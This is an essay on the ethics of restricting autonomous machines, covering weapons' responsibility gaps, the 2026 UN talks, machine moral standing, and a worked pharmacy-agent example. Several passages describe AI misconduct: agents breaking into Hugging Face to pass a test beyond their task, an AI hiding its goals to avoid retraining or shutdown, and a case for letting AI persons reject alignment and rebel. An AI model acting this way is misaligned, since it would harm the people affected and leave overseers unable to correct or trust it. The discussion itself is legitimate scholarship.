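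Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned. It understands the situation and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge, so who should be charged when an AI does it?

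The programmers would be to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would if an artillery shell landed off target. This seems fair for simple weapons, but the more a weapon selects its own targets, the less the officer's order determines whom it kills. At some point, the argument goes, it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the targets the weapon selected.

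The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but for Sparrow this is punishment only if the machine suffers in such a way that people would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using robots, which was to avoid risking anyone's life.

If none of the three can fairly answer for the deaths, using the weapon breaks the condition for a just war. The army could still hold the officer responsible, but it would risk punishing them for a choice they didn't control. Sparrow concludes that such weapons are unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who sends them out. This conclusion did not cover the weapons of 2007, which still resembled artillery in the relevant way.

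A comparison with child soldiers supports the idea that an agent can be too independent to count as a tool and still not be responsible for what it does. A child with a rifle makes real choices that the commander doesn't control, but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. But the comparison also works against Sparrow's argument. If a commander armed ten-year-olds and then pointed out that the children had picked their own targets, few people would accept the excuse, and most would blame the commander more.

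The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. Sparrow writes that autonomy and moral responsibility go together, so nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. That is plausible for moral autonomy, but it doesn't follow from machine autonomy. A weapon may pick its targets without anyone's approval and still be unable to take the blame in place of the officer who launched it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* similarly objects that such arguments rely on an incoherent picture of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Child soldiers suggest that this combination is possible, but that is much easier to believe of a child than of targeting software.

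### Holding people to the decision to deploy

The most common reply to both arguments is that people answer for the decision to use the machine. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. A commander who knows what a weapon tends to do, and can decide whether to send it, has a kind of control even without choosing each target. The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, and argues that people can demand an explanation or insist that someone put things right without proving that one person controlled the act.

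This reply works well for harms that the people in charge could expect, but less well for a commander who tested a weapon thoroughly, confined it to an empty stretch of sea and still saw it sink a hospital ship. The commander may have done nothing wrong. The same is true of a commander whose well-trained soldier suddenly murders a prisoner, but in that case the soldier is to blame. When the weapon causes the harm, there is no such person to blame, and this seems to be the part of the responsibility gap that the reply leaves unresolved.

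In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This answers the complaint that blaming the officer is unfair, at least if the person is free to refuse, but it is less clear that anyone can volunteer for blame. A general can promise to resign or to compensate the victims, but a promise doesn't make the general guilty of something they neither did nor could have prevented.

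Other philosophers think the problem is that too many people are responsible, not too few. A government orders a weapon, a company builds it, officers test it and a commander launches it. Each may bear some responsibility for what the weapon does, and each can blame the others. If this is the real difficulty, a ban would help less than a rule requiring the person who will answer for a machine to be named before anyone switches it on.

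What the victims want also matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four kinds. In the first, nobody can fairly be blamed. In the second, people cannot explain the system's actions to those affected. In the third, officials who use a system cannot explain its actions to the public. In the fourth, the people who build and use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm. A ban would close all four gaps, but in many cases better design and clearer duties might too. If the pharmacy agent sent a patient the wrong dose, the error might be easier to explain from its log than a similar error would be from a busy pharmacist's memory, provided the log included what actually led to the error.

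The responsibility gap is a reason to forbid using a machine where nobody has accepted responsibility for deploying it, or where the people in charge know too little about it to make an informed choice. If people can answer for deployment, the gap is not a reason to forbid the machine itself. Liability law can also make a company pay when nobody is morally at fault.

### Accepting a gap or blaming the machine

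A different reply is that some responsibility gaps are acceptable, or even welcome. The philosopher John Danaher points to tragic choices, where every option leaves somebody badly wronged or harmed. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for years, and one family may never forgive the decision, even if nobody could have chosen better. Danaher argues that handing some such choices to machines could spare people that burden.

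This is appealing in a hospital, but much less so in a war. A soldier's reluctance to kill helps limit killing, and a government that could fight without burdening anyone's conscience might fight more often. Linda Eggert, a philosopher who has analysed the delegation of harmful decisions to machines, objects more generally that some decisions should be difficult, because being troubled by them is part of taking other people's rights seriously.

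Eggert nevertheless doubts that a responsibility gap is always a decisive reason to reject a machine. Punishment requires someone who is morally responsible, but compensation doesn't. A company might owe compensation because its machine caused the injury, or because it accepted the duty beforehand. If two options cause equal harm, the one that leaves somebody to answer for it is better. But Eggert calls it "fetishistic" to prefer more harm merely so that someone will be answerable.

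In the pharmacy example, keeping the pharmacists so that patients have someone to blame would mean that routine errors harm 20 patients a year instead of 10. Being able to blame someone would have to matter a great deal to justify 10 more injuries, especially since many pharmacists' errors are honest slips for which nobody deserves much blame. The responsibility gap is therefore a better argument for choosing between machines of similar safety than for rejecting a much safer one.

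Finally, future machines might deserve blame themselves. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes up the objection that nobody could fittingly be punished, and considers whether the robot could be. If so, Sparrow's third candidate, the robot itself, could be held responsible, and the responsibility gap would give less reason for restriction. But a robot that could deserve punishment could presumably also suffer injustice, so its owners would have to justify sending it into danger. Companies would also be tempted to blame robots for their own carelessness.

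### Dignity and respect

The second reason for restriction would remain even if there were always someone to hold responsible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned that allowing fully autonomous weapons to kill would cross a "moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Accuracy doesn't move a line of that kind. The thought behind it is usually an argument from dignity:

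1. To kill a person without violating their dignity, someone must recognise them as a person and judge that there is sufficient reason to kill them.
2. A machine can't do this, because it only matches what its sensors detect to a description of a target.
3. Therefore, a machine that kills a person violates their dignity, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed the same person.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, develops a version of this argument in which the weapon itself conveys disrespect for the enemy. A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ morally in this respect from the ones armies already accept. This is a strong objection, because if dignity requires individual judgement, much of modern warfare violates it. An artillery crew firing at a map reference, for example, never sees the people it kills or considers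 whether each of them should die.

But supporters of the dignity argument could accept that conclusion for some existing weapons. An anti-personnel mine also kills whoever steps on it, and many countries have banned such mines. In his earlier article, Sparrow says that part of what is wrong with them is that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. The question is then whether an autonomous weapon is more like a mine or more like artillery. Although it moves, a weapon that roams for hours looking for people who fit a description seems closer to a mine.

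### Judgement, and Eggert on systems without duties

A related argument is that machines lack moral judgement. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser as holding that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code, and that a machine can't act for the right reasons. The first claim is somewhat weaker now, because modern AI systems learn from examples and don't need a complete list of rules. The second applies however well the machine behaves. But soldiers also act for bad reasons, and an army doesn't call off a lawful attack because one of its gunners hates the enemy.

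Eggert argues that one person normally violates another's right not to be harmed by breaching a duty, but today's machines have no duties in the usual sense. If a machine kills an innocent person and no human has breached a duty, it is hard to explain how anyone has wronged the victim, although it seems clear that the victim has suffered more than an accident.

Eggert considers three ways out and finds none of them satisfactory:

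- **Treat the death as bad luck, like a lightning strike.** This would give too little weight to the victim's rights, and could weaken the family's claim to compensation.
- **Accept that something can violate a right without being a moral agent.** The philosopher Judith Thomson held a view like this, but critics reply that even a falling boulder could then violate someone's rights.
- **Program the machine to behave as though it had duties.** Eggert replies that complying with a duty means knowing that one is under it and choosing to do what it requires.

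The last of these deserves more credit than Eggert gives it. A civilian survives whether a machine spares them because of a rule or a soldier spares them out of respect. The puzzle also arises only when no human is at fault, and the replies to Matthias suggest that this is fairly unusual.

Eggert argues more persuasively that a good decision-maker must notice what is morally important in a situation, weigh it, and want to get the answer right. Nobody would knowingly appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, even one who knew sentencing law very well. The July break-in suggests why wanting to get the answer right matters, since agents attacked even after writing that the attack was outside their task. People do this too, but most have at least some wish to do the right thing, and society depends on it.

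Eggert treats the lack of these capacities as a reason against delegating a decision, but how strong a reason depends on the decision. It may be conclusive for criminal sentencing and irrelevant to sorting recycling. In the pharmacy, checking whether a repeat prescription is still valid requires accuracy more than moral judgement. But if a medicine ran short, many people would want a person to choose which patients went without. A regulator could leave that choice to a pharmacist and let the agent handle the other renewals.

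Eggert also warns that delegation could seem to make a wrong act permissible. Many people think it is wrong to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, even to save five others, partly because the pusher would be using that person as a means. A robot might not be capable of that kind of wrong, but it would be absurd if people could make the killing acceptable by building a robot to do the pushing. Eggert suggests focusing on the rights of potential victims, for example with a rule that an autonomous weapon must never kill civilians. People could apply such a rule without working out what the machine intended.

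### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that robots could obey the laws of war better than human soldiers. His claim is about robots that could be developed, not the weapons armies already have. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a soldier unsure about an approaching stranger might shoot. It doesn't feel fear or want revenge. It may also be able to combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin proposed building in a component that would block any attack that broke the rules.

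At the United Nations, Russia similarly argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the humanitarian harm of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect people in armed conflicts, is sceptical. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) points out that promoters of new weapons often promise more precise and humane warfare, but today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation. This is a good reason to distrust the promise, but it doesn't refute Arkin. Some of the devastation may result from which targets commanders chose and how many civilians they were willing to kill, and accurate weapons don't prevent such decisions.

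Surrender is a harder test for Arkin's robots. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands becomes a protected person within seconds, and a weapon has to interpret the gesture in context, as Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?") explains. Soldiers also sometimes misread or ignore a surrender. Finding out which does better would require comparing them in similar fighting, but autonomous weapons have no equivalent of Waymo's record of injury crashes. Armies have little reason to publish their mistakes, and a robot that performs well in exercises may not do so against an enemy trying to deceive it.

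Eggert would also set a stricter standard than Arkin's comparison suggests. People partly excuse a soldier who kills the wrong person under fire, because fear and confusion make careful judgement almost impossible. That excuse doesn't apply to a machine, so matching an average soldier wouldn't be enough.

Even if Arkin were right, the argument from dignity would still count against the robots. But its supporters would then have to explain to civilians why more of them should die so that a human being makes the decision. If robots reliably killed half as many civilians, insisting on human decisions would be very hard to defend, because the extra victims would lose their lives, which is worse than losing dignity. Nobody has yet shown that robots would do this, so an army that refuses to let machines decide whom to kill may not be causing any extra deaths.

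### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In these talks, an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone has activated it. A drone whose operator picks the target and orders the strike doesn't count, even if it flies itself to the target.

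Reports disagree about how far such weapons have already spread. The ICRC calls them a reality, and The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* says Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, but IBTimes UK cites experts who see no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. The disagreement is partly due to a lack of public information, which A News notes often doesn't reveal how much a person was involved in a particular attack. The same uncertainty would make a treaty hard to enforce.

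In early September, a group of government experts finished three years of work by agreeing on elements for a possible set of rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that their text affirms the need for human control and judgement and restricts systems that can't comply with international law. It also reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those omissions matter for the responsibility gap because a commander can hardly answer for a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or trace.

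On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had opposed the resolution the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, which led to a meeting on the subject. A General Assembly majority can express support for a treaty, but it can't overrule an objection inside the CCW.

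The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported that Russia immediately blocked the agenda because it objected to how observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, would take part. When delegates reached the weapons, they had a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons, restrict others and keep people responsible for the use of force.

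The proposal failed, although around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

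The main positions differ on more than timing:

| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Red Cross | A binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits the rest |
| The seven sponsoring states | Immediate negotiations on a protocol with both bans and restrictions |
| Russia | Existing law already applies in full, and each state should decide how to keep human control |
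| United States | Non-binding guidelines, developed over five years, on how existing law applies |
| Israel | Existing humanitarian law is sufficient, so no new binding rules |

The opponents are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon it uses. But this general duty doesn't specify how much an officer must know about a weapon before launching it, or how long the weapon may search for targets without supervision. The ICRC argues that new rules would also help weapon makers, who could avoid costly redesigns if they knew the limits in advance.

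Supporters of a treaty also face a difficulty, because an army that insists on human approval may lose to one that doesn't, as Sparrow predicted in 2007. Battles are getting faster, and enemies can jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Each country has more reason to accept a limit if its rivals accept it too. At a preparatory meeting in September, Singapore warned that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of making and using these weapons stayed out, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The treaty's supporters can reply that waiting for those states could delay a ban until the weapons are everywhere. They often cite the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, which came before such weapons were in wide use.

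### What human control would have to mean

Many campaigners and governments want every autonomous weapon to remain under meaningful human control. This means that a person must not only be present but also understand what the machine is doing and be able to direct or stop it. The standard appeals both to people who want someone to answer for an attack and to people who want a human to decide on it.

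Almost nobody at the talks opposed human control itself. At the September meeting, Russia called it important for complying with humanitarian law, and the United States praised the experts' work on it. The countries disagree about what it requires and who decides. Italy's delegate said that under the experts' text, people may exercise control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could mean that an officer chose the area and the type of target some hours earlier and was asleep when the weapon fired. It is also unclear whether a supervisor who is awake really exercises control in practice.

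Setting limits in advance may still be enough to deal with the responsibility gap. Suppose a commander allows a weapon to attack armed people inside a fenced military zone for one hour, after tests have shown how it behaves there. The commander has decided on the place, the time and the kind of target, and can fairly be held responsible for the result even without choosing the individual victims. The ICRC recommends similar limits for weapons that attack objects such as vehicles or missiles.

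The ban would still cover the commander's weapon, because the weapon targets people. The responsibility gap can't justify that part of the ban if the commander can answer for the deaths. Its supporters need either the argument from dignity or the claim that machines can't reliably recognise a person who is surrendering. The second is easier to defend today, but it would no longer support the ban if Arkin's robots ever learned to recognise surrender as well as a careful soldier does.

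## Whether the machine has a claim to freedom

Anyone who restricts a person's freedom owes that person a justification. The best-known standard is the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets society limit an adult's freedom against their will only to prevent harm to others. Not every risk of harm is reason enough, since anyone who leaves the house might hurt somebody. Free societies mostly reserve their heaviest limits, such as prison, for people who have broken a law or who pose a specific danger. A rule that limits all autonomous machines in advance requires neither, and a few philosophers think such rules could one day wrong the machines.

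The rule has to satisfy Mill's principle because it limits people's freedom. Banning the hypothetical pharmacy agent takes a choice away from the chain that wants to use it and from the patients who would accept its service. Preventing harm to patients is the kind of reason Mill requires, but it is a weaker reason when patients know the risk and choose the agent anyway. Whether anyone also owes the agent a justification depends on whether it has moral standing, that is, whether its interests matter for its own sake.

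### Neely on interests and strangers

The philosopher Erica Neely argues that a being has moral standing if it has interests, and that it can have them without feeling pleasure or pain. A person born unable to feel pain still has an interest in what happens to their body, so a stranger who stamps on their foot for fun wrongs them. Smashing a public monument, by contrast, wrongs the public but not the monument. Neely thinks an intelligent machine able to form desires about its own existence would be more like the person than the monument. Its freedom would then matter morally, although people could limit it, as they limit each other's.

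Such a machine might be hard to recognise. In 2014, Neely suggested that if a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's in most situations, people have a reason to treat it similarly. She urged them to be generous in granting standing, because humans have wrongly denied it to others before. Chatbots have since made her suggestion harder to apply. A chatbot learns from vast amounts of human writing, so it may write that it wants to go on existing because people write such things. This makes the statement weak evidence of a desire, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot has none, since people also learn from others how to express their desires.

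Neely also makes an argument about trust in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, where she replies to two critics of machines that make moral decisions. The critics observed that most people don't expect a random stranger to harm them on purpose, and Neely asks why anyone should expect it of a random machine. Society restricts people who have seriously violated its norms, but it doesn't restrict everyone else because of them. Assuming the worst of every machine therefore looks like a double standard.

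But people trust strangers only with certain things, such as sitting next to them on a bus, and won't let one dispense their medicine without a licence. Their trust also rests on long experience of human beings, and on knowing that a stranger has a reputation to lose and can be in only one place at a time. A new machine offers none of these assurances. Neely's question is also about intentional harm, whereas a single fault in the pharmacy agent could harm 2,000 patients unintentionally.

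The charge of a double standard is right about some restrictions. Banning another company's pharmacy agent merely because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would be like suspending every pharmacist because a locksmith robbed a bank.

Some of Neely's co-authors would give machines much less freedom. Adam Poulsen would let a care robot make moral decisions only in limited situations set in advance, with safety always coming first. Alan Winfield describes an experiment in which changing less than one line of code made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive, which is faster than a stranger's character usually changes.

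### Hooker and Kim on autonomy and ethics

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that people have less to fear from a truly autonomous machine than from one that is merely independent of human control. By true autonomy they mean something close to moral autonomy. Their argument draws on Kant:

1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
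2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. Therefore, an autonomous action can't be unethical.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren for patients who are in no hurry, because the siren saves time. If that reason justifies using the siren for one ambulance, it does so for all of them. But if they all did this, drivers would start to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time. Because the reason fails once every ambulance acts on it, Hooker and Kim hold that it can't explain what the ambulance does. They would call the ambulance's use of the siren mere behaviour, like a hiccup.

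It follows, on their view, that stopping an unethical act doesn't violate anyone's autonomy, because the agent wasn't exercising any. This permission is narrow. A robot may grab the arm of someone stealing a phone, but it may not lock a person in a closet to stop them cheating on their taxes, because that would prevent innocent acts too. Hooker (2018), in an earlier version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, applies the same limit to people's treatment of machines. If an autonomous household robot wrecks the furniture between mopping the kitchen and cleaning the toilet, its owner may install a fix that interrupts the wrecking. The owner may also switch the robot off for repair if it consents, but may not throw it away.

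Adewumi and colleagues object that autonomous humans still wage wars. Hooker and Kim could answer that, by their definition, people who act unethically aren't acting autonomously. That answer preserves the claim but makes it much less reassuring. If only ethical behaviour counts as autonomous, then calling a machine autonomous describes how it has behaved so far and doesn't help predict what it will do next.

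It's also doubtful that every selfish reason defeats itself. A thief might steal because they alone have the skill for a particular theft. If everyone with that reason acted on it, nothing would change, because nobody else has it. Hooker and Kim insist on testing the real reason, stated in full generality, which deals with many such cases, but they would have to show that it deals with all of them.

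Even a perfectly ethical machine could do harm by mistake. If the pharmacy agent misreads an abbreviation, its reasons for sending out the medicine may be coherent, but the patient still gets the wrong dose. At best, the Kantian argument removes the fear of wicked machines, while the argument for restriction depends only on machines being able to make mistakes.

Hooker and Kim do not claim that anyone has built a truly autonomous machine, and they call building one an extremely daunting challenge. They regard the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. Hooker would treat a robot as an agent if it could routinely explain itself, for example by saying that it left the dishes because its joints were rusting. Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a doctoral candidate in philosophy, thinks it far-fetched to infer that AI systems are moral agents because they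 can act like moral agents, according to the University of Kansas's *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*. Chatbots now explain themselves fluently, but their explanations may leave out what influenced them, so Hooker's test is probably too easy to pass.

### Machines that would deserve freedom

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that if an AI would deserve as much moral consideration as a human being, its makers should give it a proper sense of its own worth, and enough time to explore its values and perhaps reject the ones it started with.

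One of Schwitzgebel and Garza's examples is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want nothing more than to dive into the Sun for science. It sets off as soon as it wakes and dies three days later in ecstasy. A second probe makes the same dive after a childhood, an education and a career as a solar scientist. Even if the two probes differ only in their memories, Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second probe's choice is more fully its own.

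Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, argues against putting safety first. He calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. A safe and aligned system can't reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression. Schwitzgebel thinks any system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do this, and therefore that no such system should be safe and aligned, however happy it is. He accepts that a soldier may admirably die to save a child, but thinks it would be a mistake to die to save the child's left hand, and a fully safe AI would have to make that sacrifice too. Neely similarly objects that Asimov's first law would deny a true AI the right to defend itself.

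The argument depends on a very demanding idea of safety. People rely on their neighbours not to murder them, but the neighbours are still free to quarrel with them, quit their jobs and refuse favours. A machine could similarly be relied on not to cause the gravest harms and be free in most other matters. Schwitzgebel gives good reason not to design a person who will put up with anything, but this more limited kind of safety doesn't require that.

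Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, concludes that designing an AI with moral status to want only to serve impairs its autonomy. The AI he considers enjoys serving, nobody coerces it, and it could leave whenever it liked. But all its desires derive from somebody else's, so it wants to vacuum only because a person wants a clean floor. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife so devoted to serving her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants.

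One objection is that people bred labradors to enjoy fetching, apparently without wronging them. Bales replies that a labrador has many desires that don't depend on anybody's whims. Another objection is that the servant would otherwise not exist, so its makers haven't made it worse off. Bales answers that it is wrong for a couple to have a child solely to sell it into slavery, even if the child would rather be alive than never have existed.

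Bales claims only that there is a strong reason not to build willing servants, and that other reasons might outweigh it. The argument also concerns what designers make a machine want, whereas most restrictions concern what it may do. Even if the pharmacy agent had a rich life of its own, the law could bar it from dispensing opioids, as it bars most people.

### Design, confinement and the choice not to build

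None of these arguments shows that any present system has interests. Bales presumes that today's AI lacks moral status, and Schwitzgebel doesn't expect anyone to settle within the next twenty years how to detect consciousness in a machine. The pharmacy agent might have interests, but this uncertainty makes its claim weak against that of patients, whose interests nobody doubts.

Designing a limited machine also seems different from confining a person. *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (Chomanski, 2023) compares two professors who want a student to become a philosopher. One slips a mind-control pill into the student's water, and the other steers a first-year student who has no career plans. The pill overrides values the student already has. A programmer who builds an artificial person with a wish to serve overrides no existing values, because the person did not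 exist before. Chomanski concludes that criminal law should generally permit building such persons even if it is immoral, perhaps with an exception for extreme servility.

The distinction is real, but it doesn't make every design acceptable, since the child the couple plan to sell has no existing will either. It also doesn't cover restrictions on a machine that is already running. If the machine had desires, retraining it to remove them would be rather like the pill. In *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs*, Schwitzgebel (2023) objects to testing a superintelligent AI inside a simulated world that it mistakes for the real one. If the AI were a person, this would mean deceiving and imprisoning someone innocent. He allows exceptions for very large risks, much as governments may quarantine innocent people in a pandemic, but he wants courts to supervise these exceptions.

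Schwitzgebel recommends that people who can't accept the danger of a free superintelligence not build one. Schwitzgebel and Garza would also avoid building machines whose moral status is unclear, because people might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, or might enslave beings who deserve full rights. This puts some of the strongest defenders of machine freedom close to the position of Aguirre, who would ban the most dangerous machines to protect people.

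The advice is hard to follow, because a company may not know that it has built such a machine until afterwards, if ever. Schwitzgebel also makes an exception for a safe and aligned AI person if creating one were the only way to save humanity. This exception could make the rule ineffective, because a developer who believes that a rival is about to release a dangerous superintelligence could easily conclude that the condition holds.

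### Barnett on freedom as a safety measure

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues for giving AIs legal freedoms on grounds that don't depend on whether machines can suffer. Suppose an AI agent has goals its makers don't share but isn't powerful enough to take over. If it reveals those goals, its makers may retrain it or shut it down, so it has a reason to hide them. If it could own property and make contracts, it could pursue its goals openly. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. It would probably get more by earning money and buying them than by stealing them, because stealing would risk getting it switched off. Barnett would still keep some controls on AI.

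A commenter on the essay compares this to giving burglars money so they won't break in at night. The commenter argues that whatever the law forbids, some machines will gain by breaking it. Because machines don't fall ill, a machine that stood to profit from a pandemic might secretly start one, even with a 40% chance of getting caught. Barnett answers that people with very different aims mostly live in peace, and that suitable laws would make trade more rewarding than crime for most machines too. The commenter thinks people behave well largely because nearly all of them badly want to fit in, and sees no reason to expect a powerful AI to share that desire.

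Barnett's argument works only while the law can punish the machine, so it is weakest for the machines people fear most. Legal rights are also hard to take back, so rights granted to weak machines might still be in force when much stronger ones are built.

Property rights would have done little to prevent the July break-in, because OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. A smaller freedom, such as being able to report an impossible task without losing marks, might have helped. Granting it requires no change in the law, and it fits Barnett's idea that a machine has less reason to cheat if it can achieve its goal honestly.

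### What moral standing would change

If a machine has no moral standing, nobody owes it a reason for restricting it. The argument for restriction still has to show that the restriction would reduce harm without unacceptable drawbacks, but only drawbacks for people and other beings with interests count. A regulator who switched off the pharmacy agent on a false suspicion would owe an apology only to the chain and its patients.

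If a machine has moral standing, its loss of freedom counts against the restriction, and the harm prevented must be serious enough to justify that loss. This will often be easy to show. Human pharmacists have full moral standing, and they must still qualify by law before they dispense anything. A 1% chance each year of harming 2,000 patients would justify keeping almost anyone out of a dispensary. But the regulator would need evidence about the particular machine, and would have to lift the restriction once the danger had passed.

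Standing would matter most for drastic measures. Barring the agent from opioids might harm it very little, but deleting it could take everything from it, and a newer model going on sale would no longer be a good enough reason to do so.

When several limits would protect people equally well and nobody can tell whether a machine has interests, it makes sense to choose the limit that would wrong the machine least if it did. If the pharmacy chain has to withdraw its agent, it could keep a secure copy of the software instead of deleting it. Patients would be almost as safe, and the chain could still put things right if the agent turned out to have interests.

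## How to choose a restriction that fits the harm

Few limits protect people equally well, so a regulator has to compare them. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union do something similar when a government limits somebody's rights, using a test that lawyers call proportionality. Applied to a machine, the test asks three questions:

1. Does the restriction reduce the harm?
2. Would a milder restriction do as well?
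3. Is the gain worth what people lose?

Suppose delivery robots keep bumping into pedestrians after dark. A city could prevent the collisions by banning the robots, but requiring them to carry lights might also work, and people would still get their deliveries.

The milder rule is often slightly less effective. Suppose requiring lights on the robots would prevent 95 collisions out of 100, and banning the robots would prevent all 100. A city that already required lights would prevent only five more collisions with a ban, and would have to decide whether that is worth losing the robots. Each restriction should therefore be compared with the next milder one, not with having no rule at all. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how to weigh minor injuries against late deliveries, and this test can't settle that.

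### The pharmacy agent under a scope limit

In the invented pharmacy case, the expected harm is 30 patients a year with no limit on the agent and 20 under a ban. A regulator who compared only these two options would probably choose the ban, but considering the milder option as well changes the answer.

A scope limit does better. It sets in advance where, how much, how fast or with what access a machine may act. Suppose the agent has to stop after every 2,000 renewals, about once a week, until a pharmacist has checked 50 of them, and that the fault, if it occurs, harms one patient in ten. The fault would then harm at most about 200 patients before the next check, compared with 2,000 over 20,000 renewals, or about ten weeks, without the stops. The 50 checked renewals would include at least one affected by the fault 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9^50), so a pharmacist who could recognise the error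 would almost certainly find it.

| Option | Routine errors | Expected harm from a common fault | Total patients harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 20 (1% of 2,000) | 30 |
| Ban | 20 | 0, if pharmacists share no faults | 20 |
| Scope limit | 10 | 2 (1% of 200) | 12 |

With fifty stops a year, the limit would require 2,500 checks, which would take about 210 hours at five minutes each. It lowers the expected number of harmed patients by 18 compared with an unrestricted agent, so the chain uses less than 12 hours of a pharmacist's time for each injury prevented. Banning the agent would result in eight more harmed patients a year than the limit does.

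The limit also makes the choice depend less on the chance of a fault, which nobody knows. It raises the yearly chance above which the agent would do worse than the pharmacists from 0.5% to 5%. If the chance were between 0.1% and 2%, the limited agent's expected harm would be between 10.2 and 14 patients, so a regulator wouldn't need a more exact estimate.

All this depends on the checks working. If they failed to stop the fault half the time, the total would rise to 21, slightly worse than under the ban. That could happen if each renewal looked correct on its own but the combination of drugs was dangerous. A fault that harmed every patient could also reach all 2,000 before the first stop, though complaints would probably expose it sooner.

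### Six forms of restriction

A scope limit suits the pharmacy because the worst harm there builds up over weeks. Other harms call for other rules, and regulators have six main forms to choose from:

| Form | What it prevents best | What it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Harm that nobody could repair, and uses with no acceptable version | Everything useful the machine would have done | People turn to something worse, or use the machine secretly |
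| Permit | Faults that a test can find before release | Delay and the expense of testing | The machine changes after approval or meets conditions the tests left out |
| Scope limit | Large losses from a single fault | Useful work outside the boundary | Someone draws the boundary in the wrong place, or the machine gets past it |
| Human approval | Single grave errors that a person would recognise | Staff time and speed | People approve actions without really checking them |
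| Stop control | Harm that goes on long enough for someone to notice | Usually little, unless stopping is itself dangerous | Nobody notices in time |
| Liability | Carelessness by companies that can afford to pay | Legal expenses, and some useful products that companies no longer dare to sell | The harm comes first, and the company may be unable to pay for it |

Actual rules often combine several of these. The pharmacy's limit, for example, needs a person to do the checking and a control that reliably stops the agent.

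### Bans and permits

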